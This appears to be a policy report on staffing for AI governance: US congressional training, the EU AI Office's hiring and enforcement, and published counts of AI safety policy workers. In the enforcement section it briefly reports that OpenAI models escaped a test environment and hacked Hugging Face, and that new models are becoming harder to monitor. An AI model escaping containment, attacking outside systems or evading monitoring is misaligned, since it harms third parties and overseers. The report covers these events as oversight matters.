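Stanford's boot camp lasts three days. In August 2026 the participants attended hour-long sessions on subjects including data, chips, safety, governance, health care, education, energy and the law. They also visited a robotics center and a national laboratory. Many of the speakers were academics, including Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticized Washington's attention to extinction risk. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was one of the dinner speakers, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, spoke on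 another evening.

An aide who takes a course like this should be able to ask companies better questions, but can hardly become an expert. The course devoted an hour each to robotics and the risk that AI systems behave unsafely. Of the 24 biographies, only that of Daniel Park, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, mentions an interest in AI alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems doing what people intend.

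The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a similar three-day seminar for senior congressional staff. The House's public disclosures include the seminar's agendas, MIT's *The Future of AI* (2025) and *The Future of AI* (2026).

The FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Unlike the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships, it does not place fellows in new jobs. The FAI also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior policymakers, who attend dinners and meetings with experts and travel to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The trips let them question the people who build the most advanced models, but also give the companies time with policymakers who may regulate them.

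GAO offers congressional staff shorter courses closer to their offices. More than 500 staff registered for its four AI seminars in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In 2024 GAO held three sessions in a House office building, on generative AI in health care, data privacy and data integrity. Its chief scientist also holds weekly office hours there, where aides can ask questions without arranging a formal study.

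These programs train existing aides but don't add posts. Registrations overstate the number of people trained, because one person can sign up for several seminars and miss some of them. Congress loses some of the benefit when aides leave, unless they move to another office in Congress, as Mlcek did. It is also unclear how much the courses improve legislation. The organizers don't seem to have published any comparison of how well aides judge a company's claims before and after a course.

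Companies can afford to offer Congress much more advice. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Meta and Google's total is close to the annual budget of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in today's money, although much of their lobbying was about subjects other than AI.

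### The workload in state legislatures

State legislatures are dealing with many more AI bills than their staff can study closely. Transformer reported that by about the middle of 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, an average of 28 per state. Most bills never become law, and states often copy each other's texts, but someone still has to read each bill and work out how it differs from the others.

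State legislatures vary widely in the staff they have for this work. California has a full-time legislature with professional committee staff. In many smaller states, legislators work part-time, and some have no personal aide. They rely on a central office that drafts bills and does research for all members, or on lobbyists and national groups. We found no count of state legislative staff who work on AI.

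A legislature can also ask a state agency to study the technology. GAO describes how New York did this after parents objected to facial recognition in a school. A law that took effect in December 2020 temporarily banned biometric identification in schools and required the state's technology office to report on when it might be appropriate. The office delivered its report in August 2023. A month later the education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition, but let them decide locally about other biometric tools. The state got a considered answer without hiring legislative experts, but it took almost three years, a delay that would have left a report on generative AI badly out of date.

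National organizations give states some help. Stanford ran an AI boot camp for California state officials in 2024, and GAO has briefed a legislative committee in Washington State on how to audit government use of AI. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its limits on state laws, states might have fewer AI bills to consider, and federal staff would then have to handle more of the details.

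### Technology assessment in other parliaments

Several European parliaments kept or developed offices like the one Congress closed. These offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, and GAO presented its work at the network's meetings in 2023 and 2024.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and a parliamentary committee chooses the subjects. This gives the Bundestag access to scientists without employing them all. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the office published a study of it and similar language models. The study explained how the models worked, how people might use them and what effects they might have. Transformer says Germany produced this study early because it had kept its office.

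The German study came out only a couple of months before the US GAO published a two-page summary of generative AI in June 2023. The difference in depth was larger, since GAO did not publish full assessments of generative AI until 2024. It is much harder to say whether German legislators made better decisions as a result, because the main AI law that applies in Germany came from the European Union.

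Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology serves both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It is best known for briefings of a few pages, many written with the help of doctoral students on placements of about three months. It published an introduction to AI in December 2023 and a briefing on its policy implications in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Short placements bring in up-to-date knowledge cheaply, but Parliament has to keep recruiting new people.

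Much of Britain's new AI expertise is in the government rather than Parliament. The technology department brings in people from industry for a year at a time, and the AI Security Institute can pay more than civil service rules normally allow. These people advise ministers, so Parliament can't simply tell them to check a minister's claims. Canada also has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers.

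The European Parliament has a general research service, whose staff also support a panel of members that commissions studies on science and technology. In March 2023, the service published a short briefing on general-purpose AI. The timing was useful because members were still negotiating their position on the AI Act, and there was a dispute over how to regulate such models.

No figures were found for new AI posts since 2022 at the German, British or European offices, so it is unclear whether their publications came from newly hired AI specialists or from existing staff who were given more work. Comparisons with Congress are also difficult. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that civil servants do more to develop laws in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write its own. A small assessment office may therefore be enough for Britain or Germany but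 not for the United States.

### Whether to rebuild the assessment office

In a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Kosar and Zach Graves (now at the FAI) argued for reviving the assessment office. AI has made their argument more urgent. Congress has to judge claims about dangerous capabilities, chip controls and effects on jobs, and the best-informed people often work for companies with a stake in the answer. An office that answered to Congress alone could explain where the companies agree and disagree, and what they leave out. Members might find its studies harder to dismiss if a bipartisan board approved them.

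OTA's supporters do not think GAO has filled the gap. Kosar called GAO's science team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. From 2019 to February 2025, the team issued 32 technology assessments, about five a year, and 53 two-page summaries. It also published 67 audits of federal science programs, work OTA did not have to do. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* argued that technology assessment was at risk as long as it depended on GAO's general budget.

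Graves estimates that a new office would cost close to $100 million a year. GAO's total spending per full-time employee was about $260,000 in fiscal year 2025, so the money could pay for roughly 385 people, more than twice the size of GAO's science team in 2024. If the new office spent the same share of its time on AI as GAO appears to, judging by its assessments, its AI work would take the equivalent of about 70 full-time employees. The $100 million would increase total spending on Congress and its agencies by about 1.4 percent.

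GAO can reasonably reply that Congress already pays for much of what OTA used to do. At the same average cost, GAO's science team of 166 would have cost about $43 million, nearly as much as OTA in today's dollars. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, answered a critic by pointing to the policy simulators and AI prototypes his team had provided. In 2025 GAO said it had "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific support that the National Academy of Public Administration had identified in 2019. But GAO was judging its own work, and the academy did its review before generative AI became a major concern for Congress.

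As a compromise, the academy itself had recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office, instead of building a complete new agency. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* favors giving the science team its own budget line and more independence in its research. The team would then not have to compete with GAO's auditors for money. This approach would also be faster than starting from scratch, since the team already has scientists, a review process and contacts in Congress. However, opponents could easily find and cut a separate budget line.

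A copy of the old office might not suit today's Congress either. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and Graves thinks a successor would have to adapt because committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. A two-year study of AI would describe models that nobody used any more, so the new office would also need to update its findings every few months or concentrate on questions that change more slowly, such as who should be liable for harm.

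Hiring would be another problem. Kosar doubts that a congressional office could attract people at the cutting edge of AI, because companies can pay far more, but he thinks it could hire people who know much more than the average legislator. Those hires would know enough for many tasks, such as checking whether a bill's definition of a frontier model makes sense, but they might not know enough to judge a company's evidence that a new model is safe.

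The greatest obstacle is political. Kosar said that Congress could make its support agencies as large as it liked, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already, and few members want to argue otherwise. The GAO cut that the House committee approved in May 2026 was about $200 million, twice the estimated cost of a new assessment office.

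## The staff of the EU AI Office

The European Commission needs staff who can tell whether OpenAI, Google and other developers are obeying the EU's AI Act, whereas Congress needs technical staff mainly to help it write AI laws. Three days before the Commission gained the power to fine those developers, its AI Office had 145 staff. About half worked in the two units that enforce the Act, including 38 in the unit that deals with the most advanced models.

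### What the six units do

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes six units and two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs. Four of the units mostly promote AI: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office's projects to promote AI include a strategy to get more small businesses to use it and a program for generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector. Many staff in these units fit the definition of AI policy workers, but they don't supervise companies.

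The AI Regulation and Compliance unit (CNECT A.2) is responsible for the AI Act as a whole. In a notice for a team leader post, the European Commission (2025) described the unit's work as preparing guidance and secondary legislation, following technical standards, working with national authorities and running the secretariat of the AI Board, where member states meet. The unit also coordinates the Office's budget and staffing. It shares enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models with the AI Safety unit (CNECT A.3).

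The AI Safety unit concentrates on models that could pose "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) lists cyberattacks, people losing control of an AI, violations of fundamental rights, and chemical, biological or nuclear disasters as examples. Most of these could be catastrophic, but a violation of fundamental rights usually isn't. Some of the unit's staff may therefore work on risks that aren't catastrophic, while some lawyers in the compliance unit work on the same advanced models. Even if everyone in the safety unit worked on catastrophic risk, there would be fewer of them than the 50 full-time equivalents that one count assigns to the Office.

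### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society Gazette, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The Office took about two years to reach that size. Six months after it opened, Axel Voss put the number at about 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted a much larger Office, so he had a reason to stress how small it was. But the Commission's later figures fit his count better than its announcement. The figure of 140 was probably a plan that included unfilled posts.

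Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a staff figure for autumn 2025. In 2026, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reported the answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the safety unit just before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarized the latest estimate, from a New York Times article of September 27, 2026.

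| Date | Whole Office | Safety and compliance units together | Safety unit alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (announced) | More than 140 | – | – | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 people working on the AI Act | – | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | – | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | – | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 28, 2026 | – | – | 36 | Stan |
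| July 30, 2026 | 145 | 72 | 38 | Soares |
| About August 1, 2026 | – | 71 | – | Politis |
| September 27, 2026 | – | – | About 40 | New York Times, in Uuk |

The figures for the safety unit differ by only a few people. Staff may have joined or left between the counts, and Virkkunen may have included trainees or experts on loan from national governments. Thirty-eight is probably the best figure for the start of enforcement, because a Commission official gave it together with numbers for the compliance unit and the whole Office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She may have been counting the safety unit alone, since the compliance unit had another 34.

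The Commission's website has been an unreliable source on the growth of the office's staff. In May 2026 it still gave the previous autumn's figure of "more than 125".

The Office grew by about 40 people between December 2024 and the autumn of 2025, but by only about 20 in roughly the next ten months. In the autumn of 2025 it planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, so it either hired fewer people than it wanted or lost existing staff. The number working on the AI Act rose faster, from about 30 to 72, although Voss may not have counted everyone in the two units.

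On July 30, 2026, Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts for the Office. The posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The next day, the Associated Press reported in a story published by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. This wording could suggest that the new staff were about to start work. The safety unit also had 38 members, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

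*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier, larger plan, in which the Office wanted to add 53 people to take on more enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems. The Commission may have dropped 15 of those posts or decided to fill them with existing staff, but both explanations are guesses.

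### How the Commission hires

The Commission advertised the next group of enforcement jobs in the summer of 2026. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated that there would be about 40 posts during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. All would be contract agents, who work for the Commission on fixed terms outside the permanent civil service. The posts are probably the same as the 38 in the budget proposal, since both sets are for enforcing the AI Act and depend on the 2027 budget.

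Some more senior staff are temporary agents, who get somewhat longer first contracts. The 2025 notice for a team leader in the compliance unit shows how the terms differ:

| | Contract agents (2026 call) | Temporary agent (2025 notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Function group IV, or III for paralegals | Normally AD5, at most AD8 |
| First contract | 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
| Longest total stay | 6 years | 5 years |
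| Citizenship | EU | EU |
| Languages | Two official EU languages | Two official EU languages |

Candidates for the 2027 posts had to fill in a form by September 8, 2026, and register in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office, the EU's recruitment service. The Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. It can then invite the best matches to an interview and to computer-based multiple-choice tests, which they must pass before starting. Neither the tests nor the interview guarantees an offer. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget fell short.

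The call asked for experience well suited to the work. Technology specialists could have a background in testing models, protecting them from theft, forecasting AI progress or studying particular dangers such as loss of control. Lawyers needed at least two years of relevant experience with a master's degree, or three with a bachelor's, including practical work on compliance or investigations. The job description would have appealed to a specialist in AI alignment, but the one-year contract was probably less attractive, especially to someone who would have to move a family to Brussels.

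The terms for the team leader fit the job less well. The Commission wanted at least five years of legal experience, including four in a leadership role, but an outsider would normally start at AD5, the entry grade for university graduates. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 to someone with more experience, and AD8 only under "very exceptional circumstances". The notice advertised grades up to AD12, but the higher ones were presumably for existing officials who transferred.

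Existing officials also had priority for the team leader post, along with people who had passed one of the EU's general recruitment competitions. The Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was a good fit. This rule makes some sense for a job that requires knowledge of EU product law, but it would make much less for testing advanced models, which few permanent officials have ever done.

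### Where it loses candidates

The Commission employs only EU citizens in these jobs, which excludes the largest group of AI experts. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European experts was very small. Many move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe often prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

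Other candidates don't apply because of the salary. Transformer found that the Office's recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. EU staff can also get allowances for living abroad and for their families. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. Technical staff at leading AI companies can make more than a million dollars a year. Even Horizon's ordinary fellows in Washington have a base salary of $130,000, which is above the Office's range, although they pay more tax.

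Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The institute wants a stronger AI Office and is a donor to Transformer's publisher, but the latest call for applications supports his point. Someone who applied on the last day, in September 2026, would wait about four months for a post opening in January 2027 and more than a year for one opening in December 2027.

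The wish for a mix of nationalities may slow hiring further. In 2025 the Commission especially encouraged applications from 15 member states that were underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but it promised to choose on merit and reserve no posts. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, thought there was no fixed requirement but probably an unspoken political desire for balance. The Commission doesn't seem to publish how many candidates decline its offers or how long each appointment takes, so it is unclear whether nationality, pay or delay hinders recruitment most.

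The AI Office can attract some very good people, but not quickly or in large numbers. In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Jan Brauner, the first member of the EU's safety unit, came from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the unit from Britain's AI Security Institute, while at least two people left the Office for the institute in 2025.

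### Two senior vacancies

The Office began work without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. More than 100 days later, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the vacancies would make it harder to recruit other scientists. They also feared that the Commission would give the adviser's post to one of its own officials. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

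The Commission has since filled the scientific post with Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as Politis reported around August 1, 2026. As an outside academic, he is the kind of candidate Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for. The adviser's job includes helping to evaluate models, but the announcement came about 19 months after applications closed, so the Office had little time to benefit from Abate's advice before enforcement began.

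There seems to be no public record of anyone being appointed permanent head of the safety unit. The Commission may have filled the post without announcing it, or a deputy may be running the unit. If the post is still vacant, the unit that supervises the world's most advanced AI companies has gone more than two years without a permanent head.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has hired much faster. By Voss's count, its institute had more than 150 staff in December 2024, and by August 2025 it employed about 250, of whom about 90 were technical. Over roughly the same period, the whole EU AI Office grew from about 85 to 125. Comparing the totals understates the difference, because most of the Office's staff don't study advanced models. The EU safety unit is a closer match. It had 38 people almost a year later, most with technical backgrounds, so the British institute had perhaps three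 or four times as many technical staff.

The institute can pay more than the civil service normally does, and for many technical jobs it can hire people from almost any country. According to Transformer, the British government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared such bodies to startups within government. The AI Office would find this hard to copy because an EU regulation sets the conditions for Commission staff, including a citizenship rule that the head of the Office can't waive.

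The British institute began with £100 million in funding (about $135 million), while the AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million). These figures may cover different lengths of time, so comparing funding per staff member wouldn't be fair.

The two bodies also do different jobs. The British institute tests models and researches their risks, but it has no AI law to enforce. It can spend months on a research question and doesn't need lawyers to defend its findings in court. The Office needs both technologists and lawyers, and a company facing a large fine will examine every step of the Office's procedure. Britain's example shows that a European government can recruit dozens of AI specialists if it changes its hiring rules, but the Commission can't use it to estimate how many people are needed to enforce the AI Act.

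### The work since August 2026

An enforcement case can go through four stages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains them as follows:

1. The Office demands documents from a developer. A company that doesn't respond, or that misleads the Office, risks a fine.
2. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
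3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can tell the company to fix the problem or even to withdraw the model from the European market. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. The Commission can fine the company for the breach itself. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the 3 percent maximum would be more than €9 billion.

Each stage needs different people, and a safety unit made up entirely of machine-learning researchers would struggle to bring a case. In the call for 2027, technology specialists would design and run the tests, and lawyers would work with them on investigations. Operations specialists would track what each company had sent and which answers were late. Paralegals would manage the evidence and deadlines.

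On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler wrote that companies whose models posed systemic risks got extra questions. His firm represents such companies in the EU, and he had found the Office very cooperative before August. Christoph had suggested in May that early requests to every company that signed the EU's code of practice would make supervision routine rather than a response to scandals. The August requests look like a step in that direction.

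By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code. If the Office dealt only with them, its two enforcement units would have fewer than three people per company, and many of those people also have other work. In November 2026 alone, the Office briefed an advisory forum on subjects from child safety to cybersecurity, and the AI Board, which the compliance unit serves, held its tenth meeting. The Commission also began consulting on a form the Office had written for organizations that must assess how high-risk AI affects people's rights.

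Under the 2026 changes to the AI Act, the Office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A separate Commission team enforces that law, so it and the Office must coordinate their work on ChatGPT. The Office recently opened channels through which it now receives public complaints, whistleblower tips and reports from businesses that build on the models.

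The Office faced an early challenge in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called this a murky area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff would not have removed this main legal difficulty, but the newspaper also found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

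*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents: how many had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. To judge the answers, the Office needs staff who can recognize an incomplete technical explanation.

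No formal evaluation or fine under the new powers seems to be public yet. This isn't strong evidence of a staff shortage, since the Commission also imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases under the Digital Services Act. But it had opened a formal case against X within months. If the AI Office is still only asking questions in the summer of 2027, a staff shortage will be a more convincing explanation. President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, so the Commission might also be avoiding a conflict with the US government.

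The Office can get some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can warn the Office about a dangerous model, and the Office can appoint members to help with evaluations. They are not Office staff, so including them in its headcount would be misleading. Christoph also thought there were too few independent experts qualified to test the most advanced models.

### Demands for more staff

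In December 2024 Voss called for more than 200 people in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and that the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the AI Act a year earlier. The two units had about 72 people seven months after his deadline. If the Commission fills all 40 planned posts and nobody leaves, they will have about 112 by the end of 2027, a little more than half what he wanted. In autumn 2026 he was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

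Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Czech site AI Founders reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had sent the Commission an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030. This may be the same letter that SaferAI and other groups sent to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen before enforcement began, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The Commission doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the request for 160 staff.

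Pour Demain's figure of 160 covers only staff who supervise general-purpose models, while the current figure of 145 covers the whole Office. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance units worked only on supervising these models, the Office would need to more than double the units' combined staff to reach 160. Voss's target of 200 covered all of the two units' work on the AI Act, so he wasn't necessarily asking for more people to supervise the models.

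Neither target is clearly based on the amount of work to be done. A better estimate would start with the number of models that pose systemic risks, how often each needs testing and how many people a test takes. Touzet advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, which would let a small team do more where the danger is greatest. In a November letter, Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about how much computing power they use. That would take specialists the Office can't easily replace with generalists.

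The Office will also have to keep the people it has. Contract agents can normally stay for no more than six years. If the technology specialists it recruited in 2024 are contract agents, they will start reaching that limit in 2030, the year by which the think tanks want 160 people in place.

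## Published counts of people working on catastrophic AI risk policy

The best-known count of people who work on AI safety outside technical research is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He put the worldwide total at about 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs), five times his estimate for 2022. The 160 supervisors that think tanks want for the EU would equal about a third of that total. A few months before McAleese, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy published a narrower count of about 258 FTEs in American AI governance outside government, most of them researchers.

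Each count is one person's work, mostly from staff pages and online biographies, and Green-Lowe's took him only a few hours.

### McAleese's two counts

In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which left out subjects such as biased software and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed organizations, estimated how many people at each worked full-time on that risk, and added up the results. His non-technical category covered governance, policy and research about the field itself. In that category he estimated 76 people at 12 named organizations and added ten for those working elsewhere.

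The total came to 86, which McAleese rounded up to about 100. His range was 41 to 203, and he wrote that he had put less research into the non-technical part of the count than the technical part.

For 2025, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, to find organizations, then visited their websites to estimate their staff. Many of the organizations also do other work, so he guessed what fraction of each one's staff focused on AI safety. His table lists 45 organizations with a total of 489 FTEs. He later changed the totals in his text to 49 organizations and 500 FTEs but left the table unchanged, so only the total of 489 can be checked organization by organization.

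McAleese classified 223 of the 489 FTEs as governance, 161 as research and 79 as advocacy. The other 26 were in forecasting, support for whistleblowers and monitoring of AI companies. The largest entries were the EU AI Office with 50 FTEs and GovAI with 40.

The table includes some people outside the AI policy workforce, such as forecasters at the research group Epoch AI. It also includes ten FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom may be lobbyists. Not everyone in it works on catastrophic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, mostly study the effects AI already has on people.

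### How fast the field grew

To find a steady annual growth rate, divide the final number by the starting number, take the root for the number of years, and subtract one. Growth from 100 to 500 in three years gives 5^(1/3) − 1, or 71 percent a year. Yet McAleese reports growth of about 30 percent a year, and his table can also produce a rate of 18 percent:

| Comparison | Starting FTEs | Final FTEs | Years | Growth per year |
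|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded totals, 2022 and 2025 | 100 | 500 | 3 | 71% |
| 2025 staffing applied to every year since 2010 | 10 | 489 | 15 | 30% |
| 2025 staffing applied to every year since 2022 | 294 | 489 | 3 | 18% |

McAleese's 30 percent is an average annual growth rate for the whole period from 2010 to 2025. His model assumes that each organization has had its 2025 staff since the year it opened, which puts the 2010 total at ten FTEs, all at DeepMind. Growth from 10 to 489 FTEs in 15 years averages 30 percent a year. He probably calculated his figure in a similar way, although he fitted a straight line to the data. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

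The assumption of constant staffing is clearly wrong for the early years. DeepMind was a new company in 2010 and can hardly have had ten people working on governance. McAleese agreed with a reader that his figure for technical researchers in 2015 was too high, and gave this assumption as the reason.

The same assumption gives a growth rate of 18 percent when applied only to the years since 2022. Organizations that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier have 294 of the 489 FTEs, and newer ones have 195. This rate is too low because the method misses all growth inside older organizations. It puts GovAI at 40 FTEs in 2022, for example, but McAleese counted ten at the time.

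The rate of 71 percent is probably too high, because McAleese's 2022 list left out many organizations that already existed. Matching the two lists separates these omissions from real growth:

| Organizations | FTEs in the 2022 count | FTEs in the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| 13 that existed by 2022 but were missing from that year's non-technical list | – | 128 |
| 20 that McAleese dates to 2023 or later | – | 195 |
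| People elsewhere | 10 | – |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The earlier total omits 13 organizations, so comparing the two totals counts all 128 of their FTEs as growth. Many of these people must already have been at work in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the 13, had 24 staff in May of that year.

The 12 organizations on both lists grew by a factor of 2.2, or about 30 percent a year. If the 13 organizations missing from the 2022 total grew at the same rate, they had about 59 FTEs that year, which raises the total from 86 to about 145. Growth from 145 to 489 is 50 percent a year. This rough estimate is more plausible than either 71 or 18 percent, but it still depends on McAleese's guesses about individual organizations.

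Some of those guesses look doubtful. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, rose from 4 FTEs to 25, which may mostly reflect a looser judgment about whom to count. Five of the 12 organizations have the same figure in both years, including OpenAI, which is listed with ten people each time although the company had grown several times over.

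The uncertainty about the 2022 count affects the estimated growth rate even more. Growth to 500 was 35 percent a year if the true 2022 count was 203, the top of McAleese's range, and 130 percent a year if it was 41.

McAleese also counted researchers who listed "AI governance" as a subject on their Google Scholar profiles. He found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025, a rise of at least 88 percent a year. But the phrase became much more common after ChatGPT's release, so some of these people may just have renamed work they already did.

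The organizations that McAleese lists as founded in 2023 have 88 FTEs, those from 2024 have 96, and those from 2025 have 11. The AI Office accounts for more than half of the 2024 figure. The drop in 2025 is weak evidence of a slowdown, because he published in September and a search is likely to miss organizations that are only a few months old.

### Errors in both directions

Several entries in McAleese's table can be compared with other evidence:

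| Organization | FTEs in McAleese's table | Other evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 50 | 38 people in the AI Safety unit in July 2026 | Too high |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | About 6, according to a researcher there | Too high |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25, plus 50 on his technical list | About 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | Too low |
| AI Policy Institute | 1 | Its website names only the director | Probably too low |
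| LawAI | Missing | 28 core staff at the end of 2025 | Too low |
| RAND | Missing | About 75 full-time at one center in 2026, including biosecurity and operations | Too low |
| IAPS | Missing | Ten people joined during 2025 | Too low |
| Center for a New American Security | Missing | Grants to study the dangers of advanced AI | Too low |

The researcher from the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that its staff covered a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. He thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs were relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, and he expected the same problem at other broad organizations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

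His 2025 table may also overestimate CSET, which it lists at 20 FTEs. A reader of the 2022 count had heard from a good source that well under ten people there focused on safety.

The entries for the AI Office and the Leverhulme Centre, which are too high, add up to about 31 FTEs. LawAI's 28 staff would nearly offset that if most of them work on advanced AI, and RAND's center would probably more than offset it. The count is therefore more likely too low than too high for the organizations it was meant to cover.

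A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on technical safety, made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at self-described AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. Some staff at such organizations do other work, but he expected the count to miss many more people than it wrongly included. McAleese's figure for the center, taken from a website, was 10 FTEs, while the researcher estimated 18. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing and asked McAleese to publish his criteria for what counted as AI safety.

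McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of AI safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said his count would miss, for example, a researcher who splits their time between safety and ordinary work on language models, and that he might add an "other" category for such people. The critic answered that the count would also miss people who worked almost entirely on safety for employers that didn't use the label.

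This problem is probably worse in policy than in technical research, because so much policy work happens inside general-purpose institutions. McAleese's table has no entry for Congress, so it leaves out any congressional aides or fellows who work on catastrophic risk. Green-Lowe wrote that some other groups that seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk took pains to look like mainstream think tanks with broad interests.

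Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates of the number of technical researchers in past years were higher in his 2025 version than in his 2022 version. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, his current figure may also be too low, and the true one could be 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that he had included more organizations, but had also changed his model. The old model assumed gradual growth at each organization, while the new one applied today's staff count to every year. This change raises past estimates even if he found nobody new, so the revisions only partly support the reader's argument.

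### Estimates from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026, but some people have given higher estimates. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says his total of 1,100 people, including technical researchers, may be an undercount for the same reason the Berkeley critic gave. It estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AI that can match humans at most mental work.

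If 45 percent worked outside technical research, as in McAleese's count, a total of 3,000 people would include about 1,350 in non-technical roles. But 80,000 Hours did not publish a list or divide its estimate this way. It had little reason to exaggerate the number, because it encourages people to enter the field partly on the grounds that so few work in it.

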